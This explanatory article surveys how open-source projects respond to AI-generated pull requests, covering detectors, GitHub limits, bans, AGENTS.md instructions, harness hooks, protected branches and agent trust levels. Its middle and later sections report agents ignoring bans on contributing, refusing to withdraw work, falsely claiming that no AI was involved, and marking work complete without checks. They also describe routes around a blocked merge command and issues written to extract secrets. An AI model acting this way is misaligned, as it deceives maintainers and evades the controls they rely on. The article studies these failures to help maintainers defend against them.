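If a cap works and fewer people break it, a larger share of the accusations based on the check will be false. The check would therefore be least fair to people in a project where violations are rare.

The detector tested by Horikawa and colleagues shows the same effect with real data. Of 1,000 commits, 59 came from agents, and the detector caught about 29 of them. It also flagged about 59 of the 941 human commits, or 6 percent. If people had carefully checked half of the 29 flagged agent commits, only about 15 of the 88 flagged commits, or roughly one in six, would be unchecked agent work.

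Asking flagged contributors about their changes, as a second step, can remove most of the false accusations. Suppose the maintainer asks all 24 a question, which takes 48 minutes at two minutes each. Of the 16 who broke the cap, 14 give a poor answer or none, while seven of the eight innocent contributors answer well. The maintainer then closes 15 pull requests, only one of which is innocent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it is reasonable to question a contributor because of a flag, but hard to justify a ban on that basis.

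### How maintainers treated 1,786 suspected slop pull requests

Raskin and colleagues provide the best record of what maintainers do with contributions they consider slop. They searched titles and labels for terms such as "slop" or "ai spam" and found 1,959 pull requests. They manually removed 173 false matches, such as those where "slop" meant something else. The remaining 1,786 came from 1,074 people or bots. At least two researchers then read the discussion of each pull request that was still available and recorded the reasons that maintainers or bots gave.

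Maintainers, bots or the contributors themselves closed 97.9 percent of these pull requests without merging them, half within about six hours. Maintainers merged 11, and 27 were still open. Because the maintainers had already marked these pull requests as bad, the low merge rate doesn't show that they were right about AI.

The table lists the most common reasons and a few others that are easy to verify. A pull request can have more than one reason.

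| Reason for marking or closing | By maintainers | By bots |
|---|---|---|
| None given | 439 | 0 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 | 0 |
| The changes made no sense | 122 | 0 |
| Looked AI-generated, with no further reason | 117 | 54 |
| The changes had no value | 92 | 0 |
| Broke other contribution rules | 88 | 79 |
| The contributor's profile | 82 | 12 |
| Duplicated another open pull request | 76 | 0 |
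| Too little evidence of testing | 67 | 10 |
| Didn't fix the problem | 64 | 0 |
| Build failed | 42 | 0 |
| Contained an AI's signature or message | 7 | 0 |

The 439 cases without a reason are about a quarter of the total, but 339 of them come from two projects, transformers and click. In the other 74 repositories, maintainers gave no reason in roughly one case in ten. Raskin and colleagues suspect fatigue, although some maintainers may have a rule against arguing with people who send slop, or may have explained themselves elsewhere.

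Only 141 pull requests, about 8 percent, were marked or closed for breaking an AI policy. Maintainers could have refused many of the others without such a policy, since a duplicate or a failed build is a problem whoever wrote the code. Refusing the 117 that simply looked AI-generated is harder to justify, because the contributor can't fix that fault and nobody else can check the maintainer's judgement.

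Only 4.1 percent of the contributors protested, which Raskin and colleagues take as partial evidence that maintainers seldom mistook inexperienced people for AI. That evidence is weak, because a beginner whose first pull request is labeled "slop" may well leave without arguing. The error rate can't be calculated from the study, because nobody knows how the contributors made these changes.

### Ten countermeasures

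Hora and colleagues counted 188 countermeasures against slop in the policies they surveyed and sorted them into ten kinds. The last column below is a judgement about what each kind acts on.

| Countermeasure | Count | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Close the pull request | 91 | The maintainer's view of the change |
| Ban or block the user | 39 | Identity |
| Disallow autonomous agents | 26 | Autonomy, if someone can detect it |
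| Restrict new or external contributors | 9 | Identity |
| Require approval before a pull request | 6 | The proposed change |
| Add instructions for agents | 4 | Autonomy, if the agent obeys |
| Label the pull request | 4 | Suspected autonomy |
| Limit the number of pull requests | 3 | Volume |
| Stop accepting pull requests | 3 | Identity |
| Denounce the user publicly | 3 | Identity |

These counts come from written policies, so they don't measure how often maintainers take each step. The countermeasures that policies mention most often are also among the more severe. The list doesn't include asking a question or requesting changes, probably because both are part of ordinary review and few maintainers think to mention them.

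### Questions, requests and closures

The mildest response is to ask the contributor to explain. The question should be about something that happened outside the code, such as "Which file crashed for you, and what did you see?" A contributor who used the program can answer immediately. A chatbot can invent an answer, but the maintainer can try to reproduce the crash. Screenshots are weaker proof than they used to be. One maintainer told Afroz and colleagues about AI-generated screenshots of an interface that didn't exist.

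The maintainers of vitest, a testing tool, label a pull request "maybe automated" if it seems to come entirely from AI. The pull request then closes automatically after three days unless a real person responds. Of all the countermeasures in the survey, this one comes closest to testing whether an agent is running unattended, and it takes the maintainer only a few seconds. An agent that replies to comments might get past it. Three days is also short for people who contribute only at weekends, so a week would be fairer.

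Requesting changes makes sense once the maintainer believes that a person will make them. She might ask for a smaller change or for a test that fails without the fix. An honest newcomer learns from these requests, but an unattended agent will produce one new version after another, and she has to review each one.

Closing is the usual response, and many policies promise little explanation. The maintainers of the database rqlite say they may close apparent slop "without comment". But a reason takes only a moment if the maintainer keeps a saved reply, for example:

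> We're closing this because the build fails and the description doesn't say how you tested the change. We'll reopen it if you fix the build and tell us what you ran.

The message doesn't accuse anyone of using AI, so it can't be wrong about that. It also gives the one innocent contributor among the 15 a way to try again. A bot for Electron, a toolkit for desktop apps, similarly invites people to resubmit if they think it closed their work by mistake.

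Automatic checks can do much of this before a maintainer looks at a pull request. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) reports that curl's maintainers don't review a pull request until it has passed about 200 automated jobs. The jobs run on everyone's code, so they don't single out newcomers. But an unattended agent's code can also pass them, so they enforce code quality rather than a cap on autonomy.

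Projects whose bots close or label pull requests should check that the bots still work. Many run on `pull_request_target`, a trigger that starts an automated job with access to the project's own secrets. GitHub announced in *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) that it would block the trigger by default in public repositories, because a job that runs a stranger's code this way could leak those secrets. Maintainers can still allow it for particular jobs, which is reasonable for a bot that only reads the description and adds a label, and never runs the contributor's code.

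### GitHub's limits on pull requests

For years, anyone with a GitHub account could open unlimited pull requests in most public projects, and maintainers could restrict this only temporarily. GitHub's *Limiting interactions in your repository* describes these restrictions, which last from 24 hours to six months. They can exclude accounts less than a day old, people who have never contributed to the project, or everyone without write access (permission to change the official code). Because they also apply to comments and issues, they are more useful during a sudden surge in activity than as a permanent rule.

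In February 2026, GitHub added two permanent settings. One turns pull requests off entirely, and the other lets only collaborators, the people with write access, open them (GitHub, *New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* presents such controls as immediate relief while the company works on longer-term improvements.

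In June, GitHub added a less drastic option that lets maintainers limit how many pull requests each user without write access may have open at once (GitHub, *Limit open pull requests for users without write access*, 2026). Drafts don't count towards the limit, and maintainers can exempt up to 100 trusted people. Since August, an organisation can set one limit for all its repositories (GitHub, *Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026). Chiang reports that on 28 October GitHub let maintainers automatically exempt people if their account is old enough or the project has already merged enough of their work.

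| GitHub setting | What it acts on | Can an unattended agent still submit? |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary interaction limit | Identity | Yes, from an account that meets the condition |
| Pull requests off | Everyone | No |
| Collaborators only | Identity | Yes, if it uses a collaborator's account |
| Limit on open pull requests | Volume | Yes, up to the limit |
| Exemption by account age or merged work | Identity | Yes, and without the limit |

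None of these settings limits how autonomously an agent can work. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* explains that a pull request opened by an agent counts toward its user's limit, just as one opened by hand does. If the limit is three, an unattended agent can therefore open three pull requests, while a contributor who has carefully checked four has to hold one back.

Some maintainers nevertheless use the limit as a substitute for a cap. Rouault (2026), in *Limit open pull requests from users without write access*, set it to three for MapServer, a program that publishes maps on the web, because agents were sending pull requests that Rouault was unwilling to review. The setting reduces how many each account can send, but Rouault still has to decide what to do with the first three.

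GRASS, a program for analysing geographic data, has a much looser limit. Choinière (2026), in *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, chose 20 open pull requests per user, to protect the project from a flood of submissions by one user without bothering existing contributors. The limit suits that purpose because a runaway agent could easily pass 20 in an hour, which a person rarely would.

A per-user limit does little when many people each send one pull request. In the slop study, the median contributor had one marked pull request across all the repositories. The 291 marked pull requests in click came from 256 accounts. Even a limit of one per account, counting only marked pull requests, would have let through the first from each, so it could have stopped at most 35. In transformers, the same limit could have stopped at most 156 of 454.

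Closing pull requests quickly weakens the limit further, because the limit counts only open ones and the same account may open another each time a maintainer closes one. If a maintainer closes an agent's submissions within six hours, the agent could send several batches a day. The limit also applies to one repository or organisation at a time. GitHub acknowledges that the limit does not stop someone from sending pull requests to hundreds of repositories, and says it is exploring ways to detect this.

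### Godot's rule for newcomers

In June 2026, the Godot Foundation announced that new contributors to the Godot game engine may no longer propose new features or significant refactoring without explicit permission from a maintainer. It counts anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests as new. New contributors may still fix bugs and improve documentation, and the foundation wants them to learn the code and build trust that way.

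The announcement also caps AI help at menial work such as code completion, text-search patterns, and find and replace, which is about level 2 on VisiData's scale. Contributors must disclose any AI help with code and write their own messages, though they may use machine translation. Godot already bans people automatically for using autonomous agents or vibe coding, and will continue to do so.

The newcomer rule is easier to enforce than the cap. A maintainer only has to count the contributor's merged pull requests and look at what the change does, and she can be sure of both. To enforce the cap, she has to infer how someone wrote a patch, with all the errors described above. But because the newcomer rule depends on who submits a change and its scope, it stops a careful beginner's hand-written feature and permits an agent's bug fix if nobody recognises it as an agent's work.

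Godot accepts that drawback because it has too few reviewers, and the foundation wants them to spend their time on people who may become maintainers.

Some projects set a stricter cap for newcomers. The maintainers of mypy, a tool that checks Python code for errors, close pull requests from new contributors if a language model wrote most of the code with little human input. Established contributors have more freedom, presumably because the maintainers already know whether those contributors check their work. The maintainers of transformers have rejected at least one first contribution because the project's policy didn't allow newcomers to use generative AI. Such rules are strictest for the people maintainers know least about, but maintainers still have to guess how a newcomer wrote the code.

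### Bans

A ban is the most severe response, and policies differ in how soon they allow one. The maintainers of OBS Studio, a program for recording and streaming video, say that low-effort or incorrect AI submissions "may lead to a ban". The maintainers of oxc, a set of JavaScript tools, reserve bans for people who repeatedly submit slop.

oxc's rule is safer. If a check wrongly flags 10 percent of innocent pull requests, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag two in a row from the same innocent person only 1 percent of the time. In practice the mistakes aren't independent. Someone who writes long, formal descriptions will look suspicious every time, so two flags based on style are little better than one. A maintainer can avoid this by counting only faults that anyone can verify, such as repeated submissions that don't compile, or a contributor's own statement that nobody checked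 the work.

The maintainers of Ghostty, a terminal program, have a public list of people they have denounced for contributing slop. People on the list are blocked from contributing again, and other projects may use the list too. This could save those projects from the same bad contributions, but if one maintainer misjudges someone, several projects could block that person before she has sent them anything.

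Bans also work better on people than on agents. A person may have years of work attached to an account, but an agent's operator can create a new account in minutes. A ban also can't stop an agent from retaliating outside the project, as crabby-rathbun did.

### Relief for maintainers, costs for newcomers

Maintainers who use GitHub's limit describe relief. "It's helped us want to review pull requests again," says Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, a project for building AI agents. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, which installs software on Macs and Linux computers, says the limit lets the project keep outside contributions at a level its maintainers can handle. GitHub chose these statements to promote its feature, and it gives no figures on time saved or on the quality of the remaining submissions. The statements are still believable, because a shorter queue is easier to face even if the average submission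 is no better.

The relief also helps some newcomers. One maintainer told Afroz and colleagues about searching a "torrent of nonsensical PRs" for the handful from genuine new contributors. If a limit halves the number of nonsensical PRs, a maintainer will find the genuine newcomers sooner and have more patience with them.

But newcomers are also the people these measures are most likely to hit by mistake. Their accounts are often new, and they have no merged work. They are more likely to miss a required section of the description, which is a common reason for bots to close pull requests. Those who don't speak English well may have used AI to polish their text. The bot that transformers uses lists a new GitHub account and an unusual number of copied repositories in 24 hours as common reasons for flagging a pull request, though neither is evidence about the code.

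Few of these controls apply to established contributors. The 19,000-line pull request that divided the Node.js project came from a member of its technical committee, so no limit on newcomers would have stopped it. Chiang notes that the people who hid a back door in the compression tool xz likewise published it from an account the project already trusted. Chiang therefore sees limits on outsiders as a way to reduce the volume of contributions, but not to protect a project from contributors it wrongly trusts.

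Some measures restrict newcomers much more than others. A limit of three open pull requests will hardly affect someone who is working on her first, and she can submit another once a maintainer has dealt with it. Godot's rule delays her if she wants to build a feature, but leaves her a clear path to doing so later. If only collaborators may open pull requests, she can't submit the two-line fix for the empty-file crash, however well she has tested it. Robles and German found that AI policies often aim to keep a path open for newcomers to learn. Restricting pull requests to collaborators closes the most direct one.

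No study has yet shown whether these measures reduce slop without driving away good contributors, and Hora and colleagues leave the question for future research. A project can collect some evidence by counting how many first-time contributors get a change merged in the six months before and the six months after a new restriction, and how many of them return with a second change. If submissions fall by half and the number of successful newcomers hardly changes, the restriction is probably worth keeping. If both fall by half, the maintainers have less to review but are also losing potential reviewers.

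## Limiting the agents themselves: instructions, permissions and merge rights

A maintainer who closes an unattended agent's pull request has already spent time on it, so projects also try to limit what agents do in the first place. Maintainers can write instructions that agents read, the person running an agent can configure its software to block certain actions, and the hosting platform can refuse requests from the agent's account.

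| Limit | Example | If the agent tries anyway | Can a project impose it on a stranger's agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | AGENTS.md forbids automated submissions | Nothing stops it | No, it can only ask |
| Software settings | The harness blocks the merge command | That command fails, but another may do the same thing | No, the person running the agent controls them |
| Platform rights | The agent's account can't merge | The platform refuses | Yes |

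### Instructions in AGENTS.md

JabRef is a reference manager for academic writing. An April 2026 version of its *AGENTS.md* forbids agents to write entire pull requests, reply to review comments or automate the submission of changes. Agents should never commit generated code without human review, and when in doubt they should "do nothing and ask." Most of the file, however, consists of rules for writing Java code. In JabRef's *AI Usage Policy*, the maintainers ask people not to let AI write code for them, but they apparently expect some contributors to do it anyway. The policy also requires contributors to follow AGENTS.md themselves, so they can't blame an agent for ignoring it.

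In the census *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, 79.3 percent of repositories with instruction files had rules about the agent's own behaviour.

Such a rule works only if the harness loads the file and the model follows the rule even when its user has asked for something else. Loading isn't guaranteed, since Claude Code began to support AGENTS.md only on 18 September 2026. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) also points out that these files have no built-in way to confirm that an agent followed them.

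### How often agents obey

The most relevant experiment is in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026), which asked four agents to fix 106 simple issues from 49 repositories with AI rules. Each agent got a copy of the repository as it was before the real fix, and had to produce commits and a pull request description. The rules were of four types: refuse to contribute because the project bans AI, disclose the use of AI, run certain checks, or hand a step over to a person.

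When the relevant policy was not in a file the agents loaded automatically, they opened it in only 12 of 347 runs. No agent refused to contribute in the 118 runs where the project banned AI, and none handed over the step in the 37 runs where one was reserved for a person.

Yang and colleagues then tried making the rules harder to miss. Quoting the disclosure rule in AGENTS.md raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's compliance from 37 to 77 percent, but not DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. When agents had skipped a required check, one message naming the rule brought every agent's compliance to at least 90 percent. But when the message told agents to withdraw a banned contribution, the agent that complied most often did so in 7 of 30 runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in none.

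The agents were much better at following rules that added a step to their work than rules that told them to stop. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because training rewards agents for finishing tasks and never for declining them, but they didn't test this explanation.

The results may overstate the problem a little. The agents worked in a sandbox, a closed-off environment, where preparing a patch counted as contributing, but a patch that never leaves someone's computer takes none of a maintainer's time. OpenAI and Anthropic have also since released newer models that may behave differently. Still, the agents broke rules like JabRef's ban on entire pull requests every time.

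*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) studied real work, using 621 versions of instruction files from 268 repositories and 6,541 commits that agents made under them. A language model extracted the instructions and wrote a small program to check whether agents followed each one. Of these instructions, 2,053 applied to at least one commit. Agents always followed 54.4 percent of those, never followed 37.3 percent, and followed the other 8.3 percent some of the time.

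The evidence for each instruction is limited. About a quarter of the instructions had only one relevant commit, so their compliance rate could only be 0 or 100 percent. But even among instructions with five or more relevant commits, agents followed 86.2 percent either always or never. The checking programs were a bigger weakness, because only 67 of the 94 that the researchers inspected worked correctly.

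The study also covers only instructions that leave evidence in the files. A commit can show whether an agent used the right naming style, but not whether it ran a code checker or whether a person approved the submission. The overall compliance rate is therefore weak evidence of whether agents follow the rules that matter most for a cap.

These findings count against part of the Apache Software Foundation's *AI Agents and AGENTS.md Files (Draft)*, which is not yet official guidance. Its sample rules forbid agents to publish anything or approve their own work. The draft argues that telling people to review doesn't stop an agent from posting, but "Telling the agent not to post does." This is too optimistic, because an agent that ignores a ban on contributing may well ignore a ban on posting.

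The draft is more convincing about what not to ask of an agent. An agent that writes "no third party material" in a commit message hasn't checked anything, so the statement isn't evidence. Yang and colleagues found similar false statements, with some agents naming the wrong company as their maker and some ticking a box saying that no AI was involved. A project that asks contributors how a person checked the change should expect agents to fill in that answer too. Agents are bad at following handover rules, such as an instruction to leave that answer for a person.

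AGENTS.md is still a good place for extra steps, such as running the tests or filling in a template. The maintainers of AutoGPT warned agents there that they would automatically close pull requests that didn't match the template. They built a tool to do it and then found they didn't need to run it, according to GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*

### Settings in the agent's software

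Settings are stronger than instructions because the harness applies them regardless of what the model does. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* distinguishes files of written rules from configuration files, which can specify which actions need a developer's approval. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani (2026) recommends restricting agents with a sandbox, lists of the folders they may change and the commands they may run, and hooks, which are small programs that the harness runs at set moments.

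AI-SDLC, an open-source framework for running coding agents, lets a project list commands that Claude Code may not run, such as those that merge a pull request or overwrite a branch's history. A hook checks each command against the list before Claude Code runs it and blocks any match. The project can also list files that agents may not change, including those that define its automatic tests.

An agent can easily get around a list of blocked commands, even by accident. If the hook blocks `gh pr merge`, the agent could still send the same request to GitHub's API with a different command. A sandbox without network access or the maintainer's password would stop both commands. AI-SDLC can run agents in a sandbox that restricts files and network connections. This is a sensible precaution because AI-SDLC also starts GitHub Copilot's command-line tool in autonomous mode.

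Asking a person to approve each action can lead to the rubber stamping described earlier. Osmani blames "approval fatigue" from requests that all look the same, and adds that some people give the agent far more access than it needs so it stops asking. OpenAI's Codex has an Auto-review feature that passes some of these decisions to a second agent. This may well catch more mistakes than a bored person would, but it doesn't satisfy a rule that requires a person's approval.

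A project generally can't impose these settings on outsiders. It can include a configuration file in the repository, but a contributor who copies the repository can delete the file or use a different agent. The settings are useful for agents that the project runs on its own servers, and for employees whose computers a company manages. Volunteer maintainers have to agree to use them.

### A protected branch, step by step

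Merge rights are easier to enforce because the platform checks them on its own servers. A branch is a separate line of changes in a repository, and the main branch usually holds the official code. Platforms such as GitHub let maintainers protect it, so that changes get in only under certain conditions. A project that wants to run an agent without letting it merge can set this up as follows:

1. Protect the main branch, so that every change has to go through a pull request.
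2. Require passing tests and an approval from a maintainer.
3. Give the agent its own account, which can propose changes but can't merge them and whose approval doesn't count.
4. Cancel an approval whenever someone adds new commits.
5. Require a maintainer's approval for changes to the tests' configuration, so that the agent can't pass by weakening them.
6. Apply the same rules to administrators.

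Suppose the project's agent fixes the crash on empty files from the first section. It commits the fix to its own branch and opens a pull request. If it then tries to merge, the platform blocks the merge, whatever AGENTS.md says and however the agent phrases the command. A maintainer reads the two new lines and approves them. If the agent then adds a third line, the approval lapses, and she has to review the pull request again before merging.

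The setup fails if the agent uses a maintainer's account. An agent logged in as the maintainer can do whatever she can, including approve a stranger's pull request, and the platform can't distinguish its actions from hers. The ASF draft tells agents not to merge their own work "even where you have permission to", but it is safer not to give them permission.

The platform also records only that someone clicked "approve", not whether they read the change. A maintainer who approves every change without reading it effectively gives the agent merge rights.

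Merge rights do nothing to enforce a cap on outside contributions, because strangers and their agents couldn't merge in the first place.

### Levels that an agent earns and can lose

Under some proposals, an agent starts with few rights and gains more as it proves reliable. This only makes sense for agents whose setup the project knows, because a project can learn little about an agent from a stranger's account.

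AI-SDLC has a draft specification with four levels:

| Level | What the agent may do | Suggested limit per pull request | Suggested minimum time at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Read only | No pull requests | 2 weeks |
| 1 | Draft pull requests and run tests; a person approves every change | 200 lines | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Open pull requests; only security-critical changes need approval in advance | 500 lines | 8 weeks |
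| 3 | Merge non-critical changes; only changes to the architecture need approval in advance | 1,000 lines | None |

Every agent must start at level 0 or 1. The specification suggests promoting an agent from level 1 to level 2 only if maintainers have approved at least 90 percent of its pull requests and undone no more than 2 percent of its changes, and it has caused no security incidents. The people named in the project's policy must also agree. An agent is automatically demoted to level 0 after a critical security incident, or by one level if more than 5 percent of its changes have to be undone. It must then wait out a cooling-off period and start its record again from zero.

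The thresholds are unreliable without enough tasks, and each project sets its own minimum. If 5 percent of an agent's changes are bad enough to undo, it still has a 36 percent chance of completing 20 tasks without making such a change (0.95 to the power of 20). Even an agent with a perfect record would need to complete about 150 tasks before a project could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 2 percent of its changes would need undoing. Few volunteer projects could give an agent that much work in a month or two, and by the time it finished, they might want to replace the model.

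The line limits also get looser as human review decreases. At level 1, a person reads a 200-line change before it is merged, while a 1,000-line change at level 3 may reach the official code before anyone has looked at it. A project that wants to limit the damage from a bad merge might reasonably do the opposite and set the lowest line limit for changes that are merged unread.

AI-SDLC's documents contradict each other about who may merge. The specification reserves merging for level 3, the README lets level 2 agents merge simple changes automatically, and the README's sample configuration blocks the merge command with the comment "Only humans merge". A project that adopts the framework needs to choose one of these rules.

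Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, base promotion on evidence that the agent's work was checked. Soei is their design for a system that records what agents do and compares it with what they report. It has five levels:

| Level | What the agent may do | Main evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Suggest code | None |
| L1 | Edit files with a person's approval | An accurate record of its edits, and a report of how often it leaves work unchecked |
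| L2 | Edit without approval for each step | A check behind every claim that work is finished, or a warning that there was none |
| L3 | Run several agents that build on each other's work | A record of exactly which files passed between them, and checks behind at least 95 percent of its claims |
| L4 | Merge and release software under a set policy | A signed record for each change, success on tasks with independent tests, and automatic loss of the level if results get worse |

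An agent would earn a level for one class of task at a time. It would lose the level if its results fell below the threshold, for example after a model upgrade.

Khan and Kumar K S built the recorder and ran it on 45 sessions in which one developer used Copilot's agent. In an estimated 23.4 percent of the exchanges that changed code, the agent handed the work back without checking it after its last edit. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 17.1 to 35.7 percent. The agent also marked 322 to-do items as complete after editing files, but only 136 of them (42.2 percent) had a check in between, far below the 95 percent proposed for L3.

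The figures come from one person's work with one product, and they measure only whether a check took place. The prototype can't detect whether a check passed, so it counts a failed test as evidence in the agent's favour. It can also understate the evidence, because it misses anything the developer tested by hand outside the agent.

Neither scheme has evidence that its levels work. Khan and Kumar K S tested the recorder but not the levels, and haven't built the part that would enforce them. AI-SDLC has software for blocking actions and tracking levels, but its specification and README include no test of whether agents at higher levels make fewer mistakes. Maintainers can still use the basic idea by giving an agent one narrow job, counting how often they have to correct it, and widening the job only if that number stays low.

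### A low cap for strangers and a high one for the project's own agents

MacManus (2026), in *PRs NOT Welcome*, reports that the agent framework Flue and the drawing tool tldraw refuse all outside pull requests, partly because AI usually wrote them, and prefer to use their own agents. Flue automatically closes each pull request and turns it into an issue or a discussion, so the maintainers keep the idea or bug report and discard the code.

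Vercel uses agents to work through the issues and pull requests that outsiders submit to its AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications. By late June 2026 the project had more than 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests. *Building a software factory for AI SDK* (Grammel and Dodds, 2026) describes the system Vercel built to deal with them, which has a separate agent for each task.

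On 24 July, a user asked for a way to block chosen websites in OpenAI's web search. One agent classified the request as a new feature. Another wrote a short program to confirm that the feature didn't exist, then wrote a specification for it. A third wrote the code, tested it by blocking Wikipedia in a real search, and opened a pull request. A fourth reviewed and approved the pull request. Grammel read the evidence and the code only after that, and then merged the change. The agents then adapted it for two older versions of the toolkit, and he merged those changes too.

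These agents ran unattended until Grammel's review, and uv's rule would have excluded their pull request if a stranger had sent it. VisiData would treat them as invited bots. Anyone can write an issue that tries to trick an agent into revealing secrets, so Vercel runs each agent in a sandbox with only the passwords its task needs. A person merges every change.

After four weeks, the agents were writing 25 to 35 percent of the pull requests that the project merged each week. Open issues had fallen from 1,022 to 844, about 17 percent. This account comes from Vercel, which sells products that the system runs on. Grammel and Dodds don't report how many of the merged changes later needed repairs, or how much time reviewers spent on each.

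The best argument for a double standard is that the maintainers know their own agents. They wrote the instructions, chose the tasks and can see the track record. In a video MacManus quotes, Grammel says his team comes to trust a particular setup after it has fixed a certain type of bug many times. If one of their own agents makes a mistake, the maintainers can correct its instructions or switch it off. A stranger's agent might use the same model, but the maintainers would have to judge each of its pull requests from scratch.

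Outsiders can still report bugs and test fixes. Astro, a framework for building websites, has agents that reproduce a reported bug, propose a fix and ask the person who reported it to try the fix before the maintainers look at it.

Newcomers who want to write code lose the most, as they do wherever a project closes pull requests to outsiders. Fred Schott, who created Flue, says the team is still working out "the right way to bring people on". Such a project also depends on whoever pays for its agents, and a company like Vercel can pay more easily than a group of volunteers can.

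A project's own agents can also repeat the same mistake in many places, and a reviewing agent built on the same model may miss it each time. AI-SDLC partly addresses this by having Codex review Claude's code and Claude review Codex's. Maintainers still have limited attention and may become less careful with an agent that is usually right.

Whether the double standard is fair depends on why the project has a cap, as QEMU's Peter Maydell argued about exceptions. The double standard makes sense if the cap is meant to save review time, but not if it is meant to keep out copied code, because the project's own agents pose the same risk as a stranger's.
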